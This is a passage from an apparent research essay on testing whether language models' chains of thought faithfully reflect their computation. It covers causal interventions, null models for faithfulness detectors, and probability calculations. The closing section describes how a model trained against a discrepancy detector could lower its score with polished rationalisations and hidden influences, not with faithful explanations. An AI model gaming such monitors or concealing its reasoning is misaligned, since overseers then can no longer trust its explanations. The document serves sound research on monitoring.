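$$r' = r - W_{\text{dec}}(a \odot m), \qquad \Delta p = P(\hat y \mid r) - P(\hat y \mid r')$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's original answer. If removing the concepts lowers the probability of that answer from 0.9 to 0.3, $\Delta p$ is 0.6. As a control, they removed randomly chosen concepts that were active only in the direct run. The table gives averages for LogiQA, a set of logic questions, and for GSM8K.

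| Model | LogiQA, shared | LogiQA, control | GSM8K, shared | GSM8K, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.145 | 0.068 | 0.037 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.512 | 0.178 | 0.160 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.642 | 0.172 | 0.169 | 0.096 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.197 | 0.034 | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.356 | 0.035 | 0.123 | 0.040 |

Removing the shared concepts always had a larger effect than the control. The LogiQA comparison is not quite fair, however, because the control was supposed to remove as many concepts as the main test and there weren't enough unshared ones. Llama, for instance, had about 13 shared concepts per question and only four that were active in the direct run alone. On GSM8K, the four models other than Llama had more unshared concepts than shared ones, and removing the shared ones still had about two to seven times the effect of the control.

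For some models, much of the effect came from concepts unrelated to the particular question. When Wang and colleagues left intact the concepts shared on more than 90% of questions, which may encode the multiple-choice format, $\Delta p$ on LogiQA fell by 70% for Llama and by about half for Gemma-2-9B. It did not fall for the Qwen models.

The amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of the effect. Questions with above-median overlap had an above-median $\Delta p$ only 54% of the time on average, ranging from 47% to 59% across the 20 combinations of model and dataset. This is partly because the effect sometimes hardly varied, as with Qwen3-8B on easy science questions, where the median $\Delta p$ was 1.00. Wang and colleagues removed all the shared concepts together, so we can't tell from their results what fraction of individual concepts influenced the answer.

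A large $\Delta p$ may not mean that the chain is faithful, either. It shows that the model uses certain concepts when it answers directly and that the same concepts are active after it writes a chain. We would expect this if the model had already computed the answer and the chain made no difference. But $\Delta p$ was lowest on GSM8K, where written steps seem to matter most. Ye and colleagues found that corrupting one step there removed about 97% of a Llama model's margin for the right answer. $\Delta p$ may also have been low on these problems because the direct answers had little probability to lose.

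Wang and colleagues' examples of unfaithful chains show how much the interpretation of a score depends on what it is compared with. In one example, Gemma-2-2B justifies its choice about grain and meat prices with a vague appeal to "the implicit harmony of the market". They treat the chain's $\Delta p$ of 0.22 as low, but the model's median on LogiQA is 0.21.

### Comparing CIE-Scorer with the causal test

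Wang and colleagues also compared $\Delta p$ with CIE-Scorer, using scores that CIE-Scorer's developers supplied for Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA. The rank correlation was 0.30, which Wang and colleagues call weak to moderate and take as evidence that the two methods measure complementary things.

The positive correlation is a problem for that reading. A high CIE score means that a chain is probably unfaithful, whereas a high $\Delta p$ is supposed to mean that it is faithful, so the correlation should be negative if both measures work. Wang and colleagues may have reversed one of the scores before comparing them, but they don't mention doing so. If they didn't, the chains that looked less faithful by CIE tended to look more faithful by $\Delta p$.

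The correlation of 0.30 is imprecise. The reported confidence interval for the average CIE score implies a sample of only about 85 chains, which makes the estimate compatible with true values from about 0.09 to 0.48. The CIE scores also barely varied, with a mean of 0.616 and a standard deviation of 0.010. This is odd because the detector was trained to push the scores of faithful chains towards zero and those of unfaithful chains above a margin. Either nearly all these chains were about equally faithful, or the detector could not distinguish them.

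Tests that alter the text of the chain correlated with $\Delta p$ at only about 0.10. Another method, which makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind each step and checks whether the answer changes, correlated with it at 0.25. CIE-Scorer correlated with $\Delta p$ more strongly than either, at least on this model and dataset.

### Chains that do the work

Interventions give clearer results when the researcher controls the problem and knows every intermediate value. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) gave models problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". Three worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to write out each step: B=2+3, B=5, A=1+B, A=1+5, A=6.

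They first tested when the model has computed each value. For every token position and layer, they trained a linear probe on 10,000 problems to read the values of A and B from the activations, and tested it on 2,000 others. No sum appeared in both sets, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising sums such as 2+3=5.

Before Qwen2.5-7B began its chain, the best probe identified A correctly only 18% of the time and B 51%. During the chain, accuracy rose to at least 97% for both. B became readable shortly before the model wrote its value, and A near the end. Eight other models followed the same pattern. The models had some information about B in advance, since 51% is far above chance for ten digits, but they had not worked out the final answer.

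Kudo and colleagues then tested causal use by activation patching. They ran the model on a second problem with a different answer and copied activations from that run into the first, one equation and four layers at a time. If the first run then produced the second problem's answer, the copied activations must have influenced the output. This happened often when they patched the later part of the chain, but rarely when they patched the question. The model also relied mostly on recent steps. For example, the 5 in "A=1+5" depended on the earlier "B=5" in the chain, and hardly at all on "B=2+3" in the question.

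Kudo and colleagues conclude that the chains are faithful. This is good evidence that the answer depends on the written steps, the stronger of the two definitions of faithfulness discussed at the beginning. But they kept the text of the chain fixed while they patched the question, which favours that result because the question could not affect the answer by changing what the model wrote. They say that they did not study how the question shapes the chain. They also chose problems that the models could not solve in advance, and they note that the situation may differ when a task is too easy to need a chain.

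*Reasoning Theater* (2026) found such a difference by using probes to read a model's eventual answer from its activations while the model was still writing. On easy MMLU questions that mostly test recall, the probes could read the answer long before it was clear from the text, which continued as though the answer were still undecided. On the harder, multi-step questions of GPQA-Diamond, the probes could read the answer only much later.

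The two studies are compatible, since a model can need its chain for one question and not for another. Together they suggest a test for discrepancy scores. A researcher could compare the scores of chains from problems that need written steps with those of chains from questions where the model has decided on its answer before writing the chain. Since a chain that the model doesn't need can still match its activations closely, the scores might well be low for both groups. If they are, the discrepancy score does not detect whether the answer depends on the chain.

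If a probe can read the answer early in the chain, the information is already present, but this does not prove that the rest of the chain is useless. The model's answer might still change if a later step exposed an error, and testing this requires changing that step.

### Where interventions mislead

An intervention can fail to reveal a cause when the model has another route to the same answer. In the earlier question about the director of *Persona*, a model might reach Sweden by recalling Ingmar Bergman and also associate the film's title directly with Sweden. If either route is enough, removing only one leaves the answer unchanged, and a researcher who tried each separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Removing both shows that the answer depended on them, but not which one the model would normally have used. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by removing all the shared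 concepts at once, although an unshared concept could still compensate for the loss.

The opposite error occurs when an edit damages the model. Later layers learned to process activations from ordinary text and may respond unpredictably to other activations. Zaman and Srivastava suspect a similar problem in some tests that edit text, because an explanation cut off mid-sentence is an unusual input. On LogiQA, Wang and colleagues subtracted about 61 of Qwen3-8B's 100 active concepts, so some of the fall in probability could result from how unusual the remaining activations were.

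Another of their experiments gives a reason to take this seriously. They replaced the whole activation with the contribution of the shared concepts alone and measured how much of the answer's original probability this recovered. A score of 0 means no more than an activation of all zeros would recover, and 1 means complete recovery. The average was 1.05, and for Qwen3-8B on one dataset it was 1.23. A score above 1 means that the model gave its answer a higher probability with part of the activation missing than with all of it present. Wang and colleagues suggest that the missing concepts had been interfering. The later layers may also respond too strongly to an activation unlike any they usually receive.

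Patching avoids some of this, because every copied activation comes from a real run. But it copies everything in the activation, including which words the model has just processed. When Kudo and colleagues patch the equation "A=1+5" with activations from "A=1+6" and the answer changes to 7, the change may come only from the copied digit. The result still shows that the answer depends on the chain, but not which part of the activation caused the change.

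A circuit found for one input may not generalize to others. CIE-Scorer traces a new circuit for every sentence. If a slight rewording gave a very different circuit, the discrepancy score would depend on the wording as much as on the reasoning. Researchers can check this by tracing circuits for several inputs that need the same calculation and measuring how much they overlap. It also helps to disable the circuit and test the model on unrelated tasks. If performance drops as much on those tasks as on the original one, the circuit supports processing in general, and its match with a particular explanation is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful.

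The most general objection concerns how researchers connect an explanation to activations. In causal abstraction, described earlier, they use a mapping to match an algorithm's variables to activations, then test the match by changing both together. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. They also found mappings that passed the test perfectly for language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all.

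This is because a flexible enough mapping can do the computation itself. Suppose a network produces a different activation for every arithmetic problem but never calculates anything. A mapping could learn which activation belongs to which problem, compute that B is 5, and output that value as if the network had stored it. It could also learn which activation to insert to get any output the algorithm requires. CIE-Scorer's two trained networks have some of the same flexibility, although they are much smaller and learn from few examples.

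Researchers usually limit this freedom by allowing only linear mappings, as Kudo and colleagues do with their probes. A linear probe can't easily add 2 and 3 by itself, so its success is better evidence that the model did the addition. But a model may store a value in a form that no linear mapping can read, and the test would then miss a computation that took place. Researchers therefore decide how flexible to make the mapping based on an assumption about how the model stores information, and the intervention does not test that assumption.

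## Which null models does a low discrepancy score have to beat?

A low discrepancy score means little until we know how low an unfaithful explanation would score under the same conditions. To find out, the researcher builds a null model by removing one kind of relation between the explanation and the computation, keeping everything else the same, and recomputing the score. The null in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* removes every relation at once, so two systems can beat it just by sharing a topic. A claim about faithfulness needs stricter nulls. The six below run roughly from lenient to strict. Random weights and shuffled labels test a whole detector, but the other four can also test a single explanation.

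### Another question's computation

The most lenient null pairs an explanation with the computation behind a different question. With 100 questions, a researcher can score one explanation against its own computation and the other 99. If its own computation gives the lowest discrepancy, the p-value is 1/100. Using the same explanation for every comparison controls for the possibility that a short, generic explanation might score low against almost any computation. Its score would fall below a fixed threshold, but the ranking would show that its own computation fits it no better than the rest.

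Beating this null rules out a score that is low only because the layers are wide, the chains are short, or every chain follows the same format. The same null would be an easy check on CIE-Scorer, whose trained networks could learn to ignore the circuits. Researchers could swap circuits between chains with the same number of sentences throughout the test set and measure the accuracy again. If accuracy stayed near its original average of about 75%, the detector would not depend on comparing a chain with its own circuits.

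An explanation about triangles will probably match any computation about triangles better than one about medical vocabulary, so a shared topic is enough to beat this null.

### A matched question

To remove the effect of topic, the researcher uses computations from questions with the same topic, length and answer. The triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm and a rectangle of 7 cm by 8 cm both have a perimeter of 30 cm, and the researcher can choose chains with the same number of sentences. If the triangle explanation still matches its own computation better than the rectangle's, the topic, length and answer can't be the reason. But the numbers could be, because the triangle's explanation and computation both involve 5, 12 and 13, while the rectangle's computation does not.

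The researcher should also match cases by whether the model's answer is right. The labels in *FaithCoT-Bench* are linked to correctness, and *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* reports that detection metrics fail on questions that models get wrong. Mixing right and wrong answers could hide that failure, or make a detector of wrong answers look like a detector of unfaithful reasoning.

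Close matches can be scarce. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 matched computations, because the explanation's own computation brings the total to 20. A researcher can write any number of arithmetic questions whose answer is 30, but matching is much harder for LogiQA, where each question comes with its own passage.

### The same sentences in a different order

Shuffling the sentences within a chain keeps all its names and numbers, so the chain's overall vocabulary can no longer explain a low score. The researcher leaves one side in its original order, shuffles the sentences on the other, and recomputes the discrepancy. A chain of $T$ sentences has $T!$ possible orders, including the original, so the p-value can't be lower than $1/T!$:

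| Sentences | Possible orders | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.0014 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.0002 |

A chain of three sentences can't reach a p-value of 0.05, however much lower the original order scores than the others, because it has only six possible orders. Drawing 1,000 random shuffles doesn't help, since they only repeat those six. A chain of four sentences can reach 0.05, but only if no other order ties with the original. Ties are likely when two steps are interchangeable, as in the explanation about Rome and New York, which could give either latitude first. One such pair in a four-sentence chain raises its lowest possible p-value to 2/24, or 0.083.

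Testing many chains raises the requirement further. A researcher who tests 100 chains separately and wants at most a 5% chance of any false positive needs a p-value of 0.0005 or lower for each, which is possible only if each chain has at least seven sentences. For short chains, pooling the results works better. If the original order scores lowest in both of two three-sentence chains, the combined p-value is 1/36, or 0.028, but this result applies to the pair, not to either chain alone.

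For CKA, the researcher can simply shuffle the rows of one table. FGW distance needs more care because it chooses its own matching. If $P$ is a permutation matrix, relabelling the nodes of a graph changes its node vectors from $X$ to $PX$ and its edges from $A$ to $PAP^\top$. The best matching changes along with them, so

$$\mathrm{FGW}\big(G,\ (PAP^\top, PX)\big) = \mathrm{FGW}\big(G,\ (A, X)\big)$$

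Every shuffle would give the original score, so the p-value would be 1. For a valid test, the researcher has to shuffle the sentence vectors and then draw the edges for the new order.

Even then, FGW can undo the shuffle in its matching, so only the mismatched edges can raise the score. In CIE-Scorer, the penalty for those edges is at most 0.22 for eight sentences. With $\alpha = 0.5$, which Shen and colleagues used for three of their four datasets, a shuffle can therefore raise the score by at most 0.11. A small rise can still be significant, since the p-value depends only on how the orders rank by score.

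A score that beats this null can still arise in at least two ways without shared structure. Sentence 3 may match its own circuit only because both contain "13". Two unrelated systems that change gradually over a chain will also match best in the original order, and a well-written rationalisation also puts its steps in a sensible order.

### A model with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so anything a method finds in it must come from the input, the architecture or the method. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used such networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to test saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier. They randomised the classifier's weights block by block, starting at the output, and recomputed the maps at each stage. Maps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM hardly changed even when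 the whole network was random, so they could not have shown what the trained network had learned. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change.

For two other methods, the result depended on the similarity measure. Their maps still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph, and the ranking of pixels by absolute importance stayed similar. But when Adebayo and colleagues included each pixel's sign, which shows whether it counted for or against the classification, the correlation dropped to zero almost immediately. A researcher who judged the maps by eye, or ignored the signs, would have passed both methods.

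In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to sparse autoencoders, the networks that rewrite activations as a list of features. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and randomised copies of them. Another language model described what each feature responded to and used the description to identify the tokens that activated it. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random copies as for trained models. The descriptions were close to useless when Heap and colleagues fed a trained model random noise in place of words, which suggests that much of the apparent structure came from the text.

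A different measure did distinguish the trained models from the random copies. In later layers of the trained models, features responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features in the random copies mostly responded to one token or a few. So a score may fail to beat this null because of the metric used, and another metric applied to the same activations might beat it.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model alone and instead fixed part of the autoencoder at or near random values while the rest learned. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of targeted edits to the model, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. The editing result is more troubling because researchers often treat a successful edit as proof that a feature is real. In a synthetic test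 where the true features were known, three of four standard autoencoder designs found only 7% to 9% of them while reproducing 71% of the variance. CIE-Scorer builds its circuits from the features of transcoders, which are similar to autoencoders, so a thorough check would randomise the transcoders as well as the model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a significance test. The title refers to a 2009 study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people and found apparently significant activity, because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. In the 2025 paper, probes trained to read the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT all beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly re-initialised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes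 on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

This test measures what training added, because random layers pass on much of the information already in the words. A trained model can therefore fail the test and still contain the information. Keeping the trained word embeddings and randomising only the later layers isolates what training added more precisely. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the embeddings of place names alone predicted locations with an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and random layers on top reduced it to about 0.38. The final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones.

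For a faithfulness detector, the researcher would run the same questions and chains through randomised copies of the model, retrain the detector on each, and compare how accurately the detectors separate faithful from unfaithful chains. Comparing average scores would be less useful, since Usama and Chang found that random models can be more alike than trained ones. Twenty copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05. *The Dead Salmons* also suggests randomly rotating the activations, which takes less compute but is unsuitable for CKA. CKA is invariant to rotation, so the score would stay the same whatever the model had learned.

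A detector that beats random copies must use something the model learned, but that could be grammar or common facts as easily as the reasoning behind a particular answer.

### Shuffled labels

A detector trained on human labels can also score well just because it is flexible. To test for this, the researcher shuffles the faithful and unfaithful labels in the training data, retrains the detector, and measures its accuracy on held-out chains with their original labels. Repeating this many times shows how accurate the detector can be by chance.

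The risk is greatest with small datasets. Wang and colleagues had only 161 chains from HLE-Bio for VERITAS, which uses up to 554 measurements per chain. With more measurements than chains, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Testing on held-out chains guards against this overfitting, but each shuffle would also have to repeat their selection of the best-scoring combination of features. If the chains were independent, guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.50 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the reported 0.641 with Qwen3 would probably still beat this null.

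*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) developed a related test of how much a probe can memorise. The probes identified parts of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. The control task assigned each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
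|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. Hewitt and Liang call the difference in accuracy between the two tasks selectivity, and recommend probes with high selectivity. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

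A probe may score well on random labels because the activations make some arbitrary labels easy to learn, even if the probe learns little by itself. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on random tags, although another test had suggested that it learned little by itself. For a detector, it matters more whether the real labels follow some simpler property of the chains.

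Shuffling labels only among items that share a property can test whether a score reflects more than that property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of thought would recover the answer. Patching worked more often for early positions, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. The real probes beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

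For faithfulness, the obvious restriction is to shuffle labels separately among right and wrong answers. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, this preserves the higher rate of unfaithful labels among wrong answers. A detector retrained on the shuffled labels could then still reach a balanced accuracy of 0.64 by flagging every wrong answer, so VERITAS's average margin over the null would shrink from about 0.2 to less than 0.1.

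Even a detector with a large margin would have learned only what the labels contain, and the annotators worked from the text alone.

### Another model's rationale

The last null keeps the question and the answer but replaces the explanation. The researcher asks a second model to justify the first model's answer without seeing the first model's chain, then feeds this rationale to the first model and computes the discrepancy. If the second model's rationale scores as low as the first model's own chain, the score doesn't distinguish an account of the first model's reasoning from a good argument for the same conclusion.

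Two valid rationales for 36 + 59 = 95 can describe different methods. One adds digit by digit and carries the one. Another adds 36 and 60 to get 96, then subtracts 1. Both mention the numbers in the question and end at 95. If both get equally low discrepancy scores, the scores don't show which method the model used, if it used either.

The borrowed-rationale null comes closest to a test of faithfulness because a detector could beat the other five just by recognising well-written reasoning about the right question. Such reasoning matches the question's topic and numbers, has a sensible order, requires a trained model to recognise, and tends to satisfy human annotators. The borrowed rationale also has all these qualities, so recognising them is not enough to beat this null.

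The comparison still needs controls. A model usually finds its own phrasing more predictable than another model's, and that alone could lower the discrepancy of its own chain. To control for this, the researcher can have the second model paraphrase the first model's chain, keeping every step. If the paraphrase scores lower than the borrowed rationale, familiar wording can't explain the difference, because the second model wrote both. Researchers should also choose questions that can be solved in several ways. If a question has only one sensible method, the borrowed rationale may happen to describe the first model's reasoning correctly, and a low score for it would then be correct.

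A more serious objection is that the model may use a rationale once it has read it. Kudo and colleagues found that answers to their arithmetic problems depended on the written steps, and the same could be true of steps that another model wrote. The borrowed rationale would then faithfully describe how the model reached its answer on this run, so a low discrepancy score would be correct.

Researchers can separate these cases by changing a step in the borrowed rationale and checking whether the answer changes to match. If it does, the rationale may be faithful in the causal sense, and the case should not count against the detector. If the answer stays the same, ideally after changes to each step, the model probably isn't relying on the rationale, and a low score is a false positive. Questions the model can answer before it reads any reasoning are good candidates for this second case. Researchers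 can also record the computation while the model answers without a rationale, and compare both explanations with that record. This avoids the objection but suits only explanations of the direct answer, since a model may reason differently when it writes a chain of thought.

Beating the borrowed rationale shows that a score is sensitive to something specific to the model's own steps. But the model's own chain could still be a rationalisation, with features that another model's rationalisations lack. To rule this out, researchers need chains whose hidden causes they know. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) describes a way to produce them. The researchers recorded a model's normal response, then asked the same question again with the model's earlier answer and a note that an expert considered it correct. In a second version, they added an outline of the earlier reasoning. In a third, they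 described the earlier answer as wrong and studied the cases where the model changed its answer.

According to the paper, its faithfulness score could locate the hidden dependence within the chain. The third version gives the clearest cases, because a changed answer suggests that the note had an effect. In the first version, the model would probably have given the same answer anyway, so it may have ignored the note. A discrepancy detector that beats the borrowed rationale should also give higher scores to chains that conceal the note's influence.

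### Which nulls the published detectors report

Shen and colleagues report none of these six nulls for CIE-Scorer. Their random classifier is a surprisingly low baseline, with an accuracy of 36% to 43%, because a coin flip would average 50% whatever share of the chains is unfaithful.

Wang and colleagues report none of the six for VERITAS either. They keep all chains about the same question in the same data split, so the detector can't succeed by memorizing questions, and they choose its vocabulary on separate questions. Their experiments also resemble the borrowed-rationale test, because the models mostly process chains that other models generated. But the labels describe the generating model's faithfulness, and Wang and colleagues don't compare a model's own chains with borrowed ones for the same answer.

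Most of the missing tests would take little compute. Swapping circuits between chains and reordering sentences can reuse stored activations, and retraining VERITAS on shuffled labels means refitting a linear classifier. Testing CIE-Scorer with random weights would take more compute, because each randomized copy of the model would need new circuits.

### From a low score to a probability

Suppose a detector passes a chain if its discrepancy is below a threshold. Let $\pi$ be the share of faithful chains, $f$ the share of faithful chains that pass, and $u$ the share of unfaithful chains that pass. The probability that a passing chain is faithful is

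$$\frac{\pi f}{\pi f + (1-\pi)u}$$

If $f$ is 75% and $u$ is 25%, a low score raises the probability that a chain is faithful from 70% to 87.5%, or from 40% to 67%. The starting share matters as much as the detector, and it varies greatly between datasets. By their labels, 60% to 77% of the chains in the four *FaithCoT-Bench* datasets are faithful, but only 12.5% are in BonaFide. A BonaFide chain that passed this detector would have a 30% chance of being faithful. The chance would still be only 45% if 85% of faithful chains and 15% of unfaithful ones passed, which is about what VERITAS's balanced accuracy with Qwen3 would imply if it made both kinds of error equally often.

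Balanced accuracy is not enough for this calculation. A detector that passes 95% of faithful chains and 45% of unfaithful ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.75, and so does one that passes 55% and 5%. If a chain has a 70% prior probability of being faithful, a low score raises that to 83% with the first detector and 96% with the second. Papers should therefore report both pass rates.

The null models affect the calculation through $u$, which depends on the kind of unfaithful chain. A detector might pass 25% of a benchmark's unfaithful chains, many of which have visible gaps, but 70% of polished rationalisations. If polished rationalisations are the main concern, a low score raises the probability only from 70% to 71%. The pass rate of borrowed rationales that the model does not use would be a reasonable estimate of $u$ here.

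### Training models to score low

A developer might want to reward a model for writing chains with low discrepancy. Wang and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, using VERITAS's internal trajectories to steer models towards faithful reasoning. Training might produce more faithful chains, but it would also reward unfaithful chains for passing. The table shows what a low score would then be worth:

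| Faithful chains that pass | Unfaithful chains that pass | Probability of faithfulness, from 70% | Probability of faithfulness, from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 87.5% | 66.7% |
| 75% | 50% | 77.8% | 50.0% |
| 75% | 75% | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| 95% | 90% | 71.1% | 41.3% |

In the last row, if 70% of chains are faithful both before and after training, the share that pass rises from 60% to 93.5% even though the model's explanations are no more faithful. That rise could be mistaken for success. After training, a low score is also almost no evidence that a chain is faithful.

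A model trained to lower a discrepancy score could do so in easier ways than explaining its answers accurately. It could avoid the visible gaps that annotators marked as unfaithful, or repeat the same few terms in every sentence. Training that changes the activations directly could also shift them in ways that affect the score but barely affect the output, as Davari and colleagues did with CKA. CIE-Scorer would be an especially problematic reward because it learned what counts as a small distance from a limited number of labelled chains, and a model under training would generate chains unlike any of them.

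Training could also increase the true share of faithful chains. If that share rose from 70% to 85%, most passing chains would be faithful even with the pass rates in the last row. But the overall pass rate would be almost the same (94% if the share rose, 93.5% if it didn't), so the detector could not show whether the share had risen. The developer would need a test not used in training, such as planting a note in the prompt and checking whether the chain mentions the note's influence. They would also have to measure the pass rate of borrowed rationales again, because the earlier rate was measured on the model before training.
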